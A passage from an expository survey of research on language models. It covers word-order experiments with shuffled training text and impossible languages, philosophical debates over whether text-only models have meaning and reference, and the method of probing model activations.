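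Yet a probe could predict whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural almost as well from the shuffled model (83.5%) as from the normal one (85.1%). The two tests used different sentences, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results are consistent with a model containing information that it doesn't use. A model can learn from shuffled text that *keys* is plural, but to make the verb agree, it must also identify the subject, which in English depends mostly on word order.

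Sinha and colleagues argue that even if a model learned to put shuffled words back in order, it could learn only the most likely order, while grammar concerns the actual one. If dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, a model trained only on shuffled sentences could infer who usually bites whom, but it could not learn how English expresses the less common case, in which a man bites a dog.

### How order survives shuffling

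Fine-tuning does not fully explain why the shuffled models did so well. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) added position embeddings to the model trained without them, just before fine-tuning. The model improved on only one of five tasks, and random noise also helped on that task. Apparently there was too little fine-tuning data to teach a model how to use positions, so the shuffled models must have begun to learn this from shuffled text.

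The scrambled text kept some of its order because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them. For example, *preposterous* may become the tokens *prepo*, *ster* and *ous* (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). The tokens of a split word stayed together in the right order wherever the word ended up, so a model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter.

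Words in short sentences also keep some of their original neighbours by accident when scrambled. "Dog bites man" has only two rearrangements in which every word moves: "bites man dog", which preserves "bites man", and "man dog bites", which preserves "dog bites".

To measure these effects, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models and compared their position embeddings, which develop a pattern only if something in the training text produces one. The pattern was clear when they shuffled the text before splitting it into tokens, and weaker when they shuffled it afterwards. They attribute the weaker pattern to sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences (such as *thank* in "thank you"), so a word carries some information about how far away the end of the sentence is. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus, which broke the link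 between words and sentence length. It partly returned when they drew random words from one list for short sentences and another for long ones.

They also trained two simple probes on the original large models. The first took the activations of two words and predicted which came earlier in the sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the model trained on fully shuffled text and 50.2% for the model without position embeddings. The second predicted a word's position in the sentence. It explained 68% of the variation in position for the normal model, 60% for the model trained on shuffled text and 3% for the model without position embeddings.

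Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order. But the test sentences were in normal order, and the position embeddings gave the first two models each word's place at the input. The probes show that this information is still present in the last layer, not that the shuffled model learned which orders are normal in English. The patterns in the position embeddings are better evidence that some order leaked into training.

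### Tasks that need word order

The reply's other argument was that GLUE is too easy. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the harder SuperGLUE tests and on WinoGrande. On two of the eight tasks, the fully shuffled model was again close behind the normal one. On the other six, it was 8.1 points behind on average, and the model without positions was 19.8 points behind.

The tasks with large gaps include Winograd schemas, such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To tell who *he* is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom. Swapping Sid and Mark leaves the sentence with the same words, and neither name is more closely associated with explaining, so the words alone don't show who explained it. On WinoGrande, a large set of similar puzzles where guessing gives 50%, the normal model scored 62.9%, the shuffled model 55.7% and the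 model without positions 52.7%. Even the normal model's score is low, but the shuffled model's advantage over guessing was less than half as large.

The shuffled model had learned mostly local structure. When Ravishankar and colleagues repeated the grammar probe and sorted the links by length, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words.

How much a masked model needs position information also depends on how much of the sentence it has to fill in. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) trained BERT-style models on sentences from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the correct probability of every missing word. With one word hidden, a model without position encodings did about as well as one with them, because the other words nearly determine the missing one, whatever their order. As more words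 were hidden, the model without positions fell behind, and its predictions matched the probabilities calculated from the visible words without their order.

This may help explain why Haviv and colleagues' masked model failed without positional encodings while their autoregressive models succeeded. The number of hidden words can't be the whole explanation, though, because the autoregressive models also had a causal mask. The artificial grammar had a fixed word order, so the result may not apply to languages with freer order.

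### Scrambling the input of a normally trained model

Earlier studies of GLUE found that scrambling the test sentences often changed a model's answers very little. Thang Pham and colleagues reported this in 2020 for several tasks, although the grammar task and one inference task were more sensitive to word order. A model can label a film review as negative from words like *dreadful* and *boring*, whatever order they appear in.

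Scrambling has a different effect when a model has to fill in a missing word. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-R, without fine-tuning. They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language, then shuffled all the words, shuffled only the content words, or swapped each head with a word that depends on it (a verb with its subject, for example). The table shows the percentage of hidden words that XLM-R recovered exactly.

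| Language | Normal order | Content words shuffled | Heads swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| German | 33.8 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

mBERT's results were similar. Even with five guesses, neither model exceeded 7% in any language after a full shuffle.

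Russian's case endings did not make up for lost word order. They show who did what to whom in almost any order, yet scrambling hurt accuracy no less in Russian. The models do use the endings. When Feldman and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form but kept the normal order, XLM-R's accuracy in Russian fell from 29.3% to 12.6%, although the word it had to guess was then a dictionary form too.

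Swapping heads did more damage than shuffling content words, perhaps partly because it moved more words. In English, it moved 46% of the words, while shuffling content words moved 16%.

The paper also points out that scrambling makes a sentence ill-formed as well as removing its order. A low score could mean that the model lacked the information that word order provides, or that the input was unlike anything in its training data. Scrambling also moves the gap, as in one example where "the scientist ___ the books yesterday" becomes "yesterday the the scientist books ___". A person who paid attention to the word order in the second version would probably not suggest *analyzed* either.

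As in Haviv and colleagues' shuffling experiment, a model that ignored word order would do equally well on the original and scrambled text, whether or not the scrambled text was well-formed. The collapse in performance therefore rules out the strong claim that these two models ignore order. It does not show how much they rely on order to work out grammatical relations. Testing that would require rearranged sentences that are still well-formed.

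Chang and Bergen's survey of over 250 studies of English models raises the possibility that the models' predictions are too sensitive to token position. This would be surprising if the models had learned regularities without using order.

### Asking models to restore the order

Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested whether chatbots can put scrambled text back in order. Most scrambled sentences can be rearranged in several acceptable ways, so their benchmark, OrderProbe, uses fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one correct order. An example is *qing guo qing cheng*, literally "topple state, topple city", which describes great beauty. The benchmark contains 3,543 expressions, each in all 23 wrong orders. The model has to give the original expression and explain its meaning.

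Without worked examples or written reasoning, the best of twelve models restored 31.1% of the expressions. GPT-4o restored 23.3% and Llama 2 restored 12.6%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Models often explained the meaning plausibly but got the order wrong.

Asking models to reason before answering usually helped, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 20.1% to 62.2%, while Qwen-3-8B's fell from 15.8% to 12.6%. Kang and colleagues ran the commercial models between October 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

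Korean was by far the hardest, averaging 5.7% against 25.2% for simplified Chinese. Picking one of the other orders at random would succeed about 4% of the time. Kang and colleagues suggest that a Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, which the model can use, while a single Korean syllable often does not.

Models did better on familiar expressions, as one would expect if they were recalling them from training. To test whether memory was the main limit, Kang and colleagues also invented expressions and assigned each a correct order. Models did slightly worse on these, but the result is hard to interpret because an invented expression has no conventional order to recall, and its parts may not imply a single order.

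OrderProbe provides little evidence about whether models represent the order of their input, because the task requires them to disregard a deliberately wrong order and find another. A model could represent the scrambled order perfectly and still fail. If models ignored order, though, all 23 scrambled versions of an expression would be equally difficult, but models did better when the most informative characters stayed near their usual places.

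### Impossible languages

In 2023, Noam Chomsky and colleagues made almost the opposite complaint, that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They called a language impossible if it breaks the constraints on human languages, for example by placing a word according to a count instead of grammatical structure. They argued that we can learn nothing about human language from models if they learn such languages as easily as English.

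Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of an English corpus. The languages included:

- a random shuffle, in which every sentence gets its own order
- a fixed shuffle, in which all sentences with the same number of tokens get the same scrambled order
- reversals of all or part of each sentence
- a counting rule, under which the marker for a singular or plural verb comes four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S."

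They trained five models for each language and compared their perplexity with that of models trained on English or on a close control. The random shuffle was the hardest shuffle to learn, followed by the fixed ones. The fixed shuffles differ from the random one only in following a rule, so the models must have learned something about that rule to do better on them. Models trained on the counting languages showed lower surprisal at misplaced markers than the control models did, which suggests that they had learned the counting rule less well. The main findings also held for GPT-2 models without positional encodings.

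Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 struggles with impossible languages and that Chomsky's claim is therefore wrong. Later work has questioned the comparison and whether it generalizes.

Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study does not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases into which linguists divide a sentence. The control for the counting language puts the marker directly after the verb, which one could also describe as a rule about position. The two languages might then differ in distance, not in the kind of rule. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary because it does not measure how much more impossible one language is than another.

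Other researchers extended the test beyond English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) added eight languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and concluded that GPT-2 fails to separate possible languages from impossible ones. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also found no general separation when it compared models across languages. A real language can be harder for a model than an impossible version of another.

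The effect of reversal is also disputed. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 ended training on reversed English with a loss 1.26 times its loss on normal English, while a negation rule based on odd and even numbers made almost no difference. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%. They mainly studied the effect of size. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each language than for its control.

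| Language | GPT-2 (114M parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Part of sentence reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | not given |

Jia and colleagues infer that large models come to rely on meaning and are less affected by unusual grammar. But they fine-tuned large models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, whereas Kallini and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The shrinking gaps may therefore show how well a model already trained on English adapts to a new rule, rather than how easily an untrained one would learn it. The random shuffle has no rule to adapt to, and its gap did not shrink with size in either family of large models. For Qwen2.5, it grew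 from 33.6% at half a billion parameters to 39.3% at 14 billion.

A language may be easier for models when words that help predict each other are close together, a property called information locality. This would explain much of the pattern. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) notes that the hardest languages in this research are those that disturb local statistics, such as the fixed shuffles. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, which would explain why it does so little harm in Jia and colleagues' results.

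Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that a model of human learning should fail on all impossible languages, so each one a model learns easily counts against that model. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who also co-wrote the GPT-2 study, reject this standard in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, citing a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. In their view, the useful question is which biases help a model learn, and these biases need not be specific to language.

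That dispute is about how closely models resemble people, but the evidence from both sides suggests that models represent word order. A model that learns to put a marker four words after the verb has to keep track of positions, and one that learns a fixed shuffle has to learn where each word goes. If Chomsky is right that models learn arbitrary orders as easily as natural ones, they are almost certainly using order to learn.

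### What the experiments show about tasks and about models

The gap that Sinha and colleagues found is small mostly because they tested on GLUE, where many answers can be guessed from the words alone. The gaps grew on tests such as WinoGrande, whose designers had filtered out examples with obvious clues to the answer. Even the PAWS result may overstate the shuffled model's ability, since other researchers have found that the distance between the swapped words gives a clue to the answer.

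Sinha and colleagues offer the alternative reading that people need word order less than linguists have assumed. Some support comes from a 2020 brain-imaging study by Francis Mollica and colleagues, which Ravishankar and colleagues describe. The brain's language areas responded to scrambled sentences about as strongly as to normal ones, as long as words that belonged together stayed close. When the scrambling separated those words, the response fell to the level for a list of unconnected words. Good performance on scrambled text is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent word order, just as the strong brain response to some scrambled sentences is weak evidence that people don't.

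The fully shuffled RoBERTa is about as close as anyone has come to a system that learns regularities without word order. Its success shows how much a model can learn about English from which words occur together, and in that respect it supports the distributional hypothesis. But when another noun came between the subject and the verb, it chose correctly between *is* and *are* only slightly more often than chance, while the same network trained on normal sentences was right nine times out of ten.

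## Whether text alone can supply concepts

The best-known arguments against concepts in language models are mostly about reference. If they are sound, nothing inside a model trained on text is about anything in the world, but the model could still have stable internal structure that it reuses and combines. Philosophers disagree about what makes any representation refer. On some theories, whether the model's internal structure refers to anything depends partly on what happens inside the model, while on others it depends on the model's history or on the people who wrote its training text.

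### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition contains only more words that the learner would have to look up. Harnad used this example to illustrate what he called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols that a system manipulates purely by their shapes can mean anything to the system itself, and not just to the people who read them.

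Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem for classical symbolic AI. A language model works with vectors, which are less arbitrary than symbols because training places words with similar uses close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't solve the problem by itself, because vectors related only to each other are no better connected to the world than the symbols Harnad described. They call this version the vector grounding problem.

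Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Even if neither person noticed, it seems wrong to say that the octopus means anything by "coconut", because it has encountered only the signals.

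Bender and Koller distinguish form, which is the words or signals themselves, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. In outline, their argument is:

1. A model trained only on text has access only to form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside it, namely communicative intent.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
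4. Therefore, a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

They also predicted that if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail to answer properly because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. That counts against the prediction but not against the argument, which concerns whether the answers have a meaning of their own, however good they are.

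A stronger objection to the octopus argument is that it separates form and meaning too sharply. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the arrangement of words often reflects the arrangement of things. "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered") lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear near each other. A model that learns from word order therefore also gets some information about the world. But smoke carries information about fire without meaning "fire", so the octopus argument still holds unless something turns the information into meaning.

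### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend an even stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their premises are that outputs have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is ambiguity. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, but most people would judge that what she said is false. Her intention must therefore have helped to settle what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions play this role for all expressions, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

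Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which may answer the worry that their account demands too much of ordinary speakers. The same worry arises for a related argument that Leighton discusses in *Do LLMs Speak?*. That argument is based on Paul Grice's theory, on which speakers intend their listeners to recognize their intentions, but a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without such complex intentions. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly knows both meanings of "bat" because she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She implicitly intends the animal if the animal concept explains why she spoke. A toddler could plausibly have attitudes of this kind.

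This weaker requirement also makes it harder to rule out language models. If a model had one internal state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first caused it to write "bat", it would have something much like what Sita has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it can't, because "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, but that is true only of the initial embedding. After a question about flying mammals, self-attention can add information from "flying" and "mammals" to the activation for "bat", so the later vectors differ with context. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes, rather than proves, that such vectors are interpretations of the words.

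Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several other reasons for doubting that models have the right attitudes. One is that tokenizers split text for efficiency, so tokens often don't match units of meaning. But a word's tokens can represent it jointly, even if none does alone. Another is that a transformer could also process brain scans or proteins, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. This shows that the architecture isn't specific to language, but it is weak evidence about what a particular set of trained weights represents.

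Their more serious point is that even if a model had separate vectors for the two meanings of "bat", people could interpret those vectors in many ways. But people could also interpret the patterns of activity in Sita's brain in many ways. The argument assumes that her concepts refer to animals and equipment, and it needs an explanation of why they do and vectors can't.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful and that their answers seem meaningful. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would automatically read it as one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people read a chatbot's answers in the same way, usually choosing the interpretation from which they can learn most. The two call the result ersatz meaning.

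### Meaning from relations between concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning need not come from outside the system of concepts. They rely on conceptual-role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from the part it plays in reasoning. Text is a record of people using their concepts, so a model could learn these roles from it without encountering the objects the concepts refer to.

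Logical words are the best case for getting concepts from text alone. From "it is raining" and "it is cold", one can infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from the combined sentence, either part. Someone who reliably follows these rules arguably knows everything about "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical words, which don't name anything in the world, but they think such words are few and special. It is much harder to see how inferences alone could connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

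Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even the best case, the word "and". An AND gate, a simple electronic component, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. This pattern matches the rules for "and", but the 1 could stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp, and the gate doesn't have the concept of conjunction. They conclude that a model means "and" only if the strings on either side of the word make statements. This objection to language models relies on their earlier conclusion that the models' outputs never state anything, and it gives no new reason to accept that conclusion.

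Millière and Buckner list several problems with the theory that have nothing to do with language models. If a concept's content depends on its links to all the others, changing one concept could change them all. It is also difficult to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from rules of inference. Ned Block's 1986 version of the theory also included links from the senses and to behaviour, neither of which a text-only model has in any straightforward way.

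Conceptual-role semantics fits well with the idea of a concept as something stable that a system can reuse and combine. It describes a plausible way for a text-trained model to acquire concepts in that sense, but it doesn't connect most of them to the world.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

People often refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models might do so too. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still refers to Peano and says something false about him. Her use of the name refers to him because it is connected to him through a chain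 of earlier speakers.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If a model counts as part of the community that uses the name "Peano", then the name refers to Peano when the model uses it. This challenges the octopus argument because the words in the training text already have referents, which the model doesn't have to discover.

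The main objection comes from Saul Kripke, who helped develop the theory of reference that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on. Kripke held that people who pick up a name from others must intend to use it to refer to the same thing those others did. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very undemanding, and that they see no clear argument that models lack it.

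Millière and Buckner describe two attempts from 2025 to do without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design makes it continue past patterns of use, which is what the intention was supposed to ensure. Pepp argues that people can pass on a name's reference by repeating the name involuntarily, so borrowing doesn't require an intention.

Shared names are another difficulty. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training input. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A defender could reply that the model's activations for the name differ between contexts about the boxer and contexts about the other man. But then reference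 would depend on internal states as well as on where the words came from.

Models can also apparently name things that nobody has named before, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with text characters. A new name can't get its reference from earlier use, a difficulty that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call the novel reference problem.

Even if borrowing works, it may be so easy that it tells us little about concepts. Consider the model with no layers that Elhage and colleagues described, which predicts *Obama* after *Barack* because *Obama* often follows *Barack* in text. The names it produces also have histories of meaningful use. If this model belongs to the linguistic community, its *Obama* refers to Obama, but few people would conclude that it has a concept of him. If it doesn't belong, it must fail some condition for membership, and that condition may concern what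 happens inside a model.

### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer because of how training shaped them. They reject Harnad's own solution, tying symbols to sensory representations, because it does not explain what ties those representations to the world. They reject every other kind of grounding that only connects one representation with another for the same reason.

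On their account, an internal state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world, has the function of doing so, and affects what the system does because of that information.

They consider the informational part easy. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned about it from others. A model that learns from human writing also learns about it from others.

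The function is harder to establish. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, a model's internal state could have the function of tracking a fact if training preserved the state because it tracked that fact. But training a model to predict the next token seems to reward it only for tracking text.

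Their main answer concerns preference tuning, which trains a model on ranked answers and helps turn it into a chatbot. Suppose judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Training then preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, because of how those states relate to the facts. This gives the model a standard of success that depends on the world, though it can still fail to meet that standard, just as a heart can fail to pump.

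Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" determined whether a model has states that are about something, when models are impressive even without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, because some very simple biological systems have such states and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any. Their reply seems right, since a small change in training can introduce a new standard of success.

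It is harder to say what preference tuning selects for. Judges prefer answers they believe to be true, so tuning might give internal states the function of tracking the judges' beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a similar puzzle about whether a frog's neurons, which respond to flies and sometimes to bees, represent "fly" or "fly or bee". The usual solution is to ask what the state was selected for, but this is hard to answer for preference tuning because truth and the judges' approval usually go together.

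Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions of it. Minimizing the loss in next-token prediction is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. If a structured process produced the text, the best way to compress it is to work out that process.

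This argument gives a reason to expect internal states that track the world, but training might not find the most efficient solution. The evidence that Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize comes from models of board games, which have fixed rules and clear outcomes. They accept that ordinary text is messier and claim only that pre-training can ground internal states in limited domains.

Their account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They doubt that the internal states of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, refer, because nothing in its training clearly favours tracking the world beyond what the matching requires. In SayCan, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's actions, the robot adds nothing to the model's reference, because the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. Training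 a model on the results of its actions could make a difference.

### Structure that mirrors the world

A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map mirror the relations between places in the city. Some philosophers think that internal states can represent things in the same way. If the distances between a model's vectors for cities matched the distances between the cities themselves, this structural correspondence might help make the vectors represent those cities. Probing studies of colour and space look for this kind of structure.

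The correspondence can't be enough by itself, because given enough vectors, one can find relations among them that match almost anything. As Millière and Buckner explain, the system must also use the correspondence, so that its success at a task depends on it. Similarly, however well a subway map matches the network, it guides a journey only if a passenger uses it.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real-world representational content in large language models?*, Williams (2026) sets out what a correspondence must do to ground content. He argues that models trained only on text could plausibly meet these requirements. In his view, whether they do is an empirical question that their restriction to text does not settle in advance.

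It would be hard to show whether a text-only model uses the match between its vectors and the world or only their match with patterns in the text. If disturbing the distances between a model's city vectors made it answer geography questions badly, that would show that the distances matter. But people tend to mention nearby cities together, so the same distances may match patterns in the text as well as places on the map, and a sceptic could say that the model uses only the match with the text. A better test would use cases where the map and the text patterns differ, such as two neighbouring towns that writers rarely mention together.

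Structural correspondence probably can't explain everything a model represents. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory proposes that transformers represent some things through directions and distances, but that other representations are purely nominal, with no meaningful structural relationship to what they stand for, just as the word "dog" doesn't resemble a dog.

### What the redescription fallacy does and doesn't refute

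Training a language model to predict tokens doesn't imply that predicting tokens is all it does. Likewise, natural selection favours traits that help organisms to reproduce, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is all a heart does. Dismissing all of this on the grounds that a model only predicts tokens is therefore the redescription fallacy again. People also sometimes dismiss it on the separate grounds that a model only multiplies matrices.

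Hattiangadi and Schoubye appear to commit the fallacy when they write that because developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. This assumes that a system's beliefs can only be about what its training directly rewards.

The objection that models only do arithmetic fails for a similar reason. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) answers that no computer really does linear algebra, because underneath it is all logic gates, and that the same reasoning would dismiss human thought as only sloshing chemicals. A system can fit both a low-level and a high-level description.

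Pointing out the fallacy removes a bad argument for scepticism, but it doesn't show that models have concepts. It also doesn't answer the octopus argument, which is based on what the training text lacks, not on the training objective. Nor does it answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that meaning requires intentions, or the suspicion that models succeed mostly by matching familiar patterns, which experiments on trained models can test.

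Klein also argues from the architecture, but without committing the fallacy. He classifies formats for storing information by how much order they have. A set has no order, a list puts its items in a single sequence, and a graph can have branches, like the structure of a sentence. He argues that human language processing needs something richer than a list, while the running sum of vectors in a transformer supports a list at best. If he is right, models don't process language as people do, even if they represent many of the same facts about it.

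One difficulty for Klein's argument is that people can build rich formats from simple ones. Programmers make graphs out of lookup tables, and brains presumably make maps out of neurons. Klein recognizes this, so his conclusion depends on whether trained transformers also build richer formats. He released the paper as an unfinished draft, though he stands by the general argument.

### What findings inside a model could show

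Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that discoveries about how models work make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate language, but only when combined with a theory of understanding. Drawing conclusions about reference from such discoveries likewise requires a theory of reference, since each theory treats different discoveries as evidence.

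| Position | Relevant findings inside a model |
|---|---|
| The octopus argument | Probably none. However rich the octopus's internal structure became, it would still come only from signals. |
| Meaning requires intentions | Separate states for the two senses of "bat" that explain the model's choice of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that these states have many interpretations. |
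| Conceptual role | States that support the same inferences in many different contexts. |
| Borrowed reference | None, unless membership of the linguistic community depends on internal states. |
| Grounding through training | States that carry information about the world and affect the output, along with evidence that training preserved them for that reason. |
| Structural correspondence | Relations between states that mirror relations in the world, and errors in the output when researchers disturb them. |

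Two thought experiments suggest that no study of a model's weights could settle what its words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights as one trained on English. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to match a trained model's. The untrained model would produce the same outputs, but on their account its states would refer to nothing, because no training had given them a function.

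Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning, but it doesn't follow that the models' outputs are meaningless. Someone who thinks that reference depends on history can say that one model's words have English meanings and the other's have English* meanings, even though the two models have identical weights.

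## How probing works and what a high score proves

A high probe score shows that a particular kind of probe can predict a property from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even that the model learned it, because the probe may have done most of the learning. There are controls for both problems, and without them a high score is weak evidence that the model learned or uses the property.

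### The steps of a probing study

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether activations distinguish synonyms from antonyms and other kinds of related words. Their study follows the usual steps:

1. Choose a property and collect labelled examples. Diera and Scherp took word pairs from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They used 1,000 pairs for each of five labels: synonyms (*happy*, *joyful*), antonyms (*happy*, *sad*), a word with a more general one (*dog*, *animal*), a word with a more specific one (*dog*, *beagle*), and unrelated words (*dog*, *table*). They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider dog and table together".
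2. Run the model on the examples and record its activations. They did this at every layer of three models and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the activations, here on 80% of the pairs. Only the probe's weights change. The model's weights stay as they were.
4. Test the probe on the remaining pairs. No word appeared in both parts of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by remembering particular words.
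5. Repeat this for every layer and compare the scores.

Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer of the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probe recognized 98% of the antonyms and 74% of the synonyms. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 91% and 72%. The averages are more reliable, because picking the layer with the best test score favours layers that scored high by chance. In all three models, the highest-scoring layer varied by relation, but most of the information was around the middle layers.

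### Linear probes and the linear representation hypothesis

The probe in that study was linear. If h is an activation, a linear probe predicts the probability of each label as

softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of learned weights for each label, and b has one learned number for each. The dot product of a row with the activation gives that label's score, so each row is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it. With two labels, the probe in effect checks which side of a flat boundary the activation is on. To predict a quantity such as a city's latitude, researchers leave out the softmax.

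Linear probes owe much of their popularity to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. Early support came from the finding that in some word embeddings, *king* minus *queen* is roughly *man* minus *woman*, as if one direction stood for gender. But this pattern was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

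The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, is probably false. For example, researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because the days repeat. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, since one can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

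Lee and colleagues propose a testable form for probing claims. A claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. It holds if some W and b let Wh + b predict the feature from the layer's activations h with a small enough average error on those inputs. They treat whether the model uses the result as a separate question.

Researchers don't yet know when to expect linear representations. The mathematical arguments for them apply to the last layer, where the model turns activations into predictions, yet in experiments they appear most clearly in the middle layers. Frequency in the training data seems to matter. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, a pair that occurs together less often in text. One would expect this kind of result from the distributional hypothesis.

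### The structural probe

Sentence structure is harder to probe for than a label because it involves every word at once. Linguists often describe it as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", *store* and *was* are adjacent in the text but four links apart in the tree, through *to*, *went* and *chef*. The tree links *chef* directly to *was*, although five words separate them in the text.

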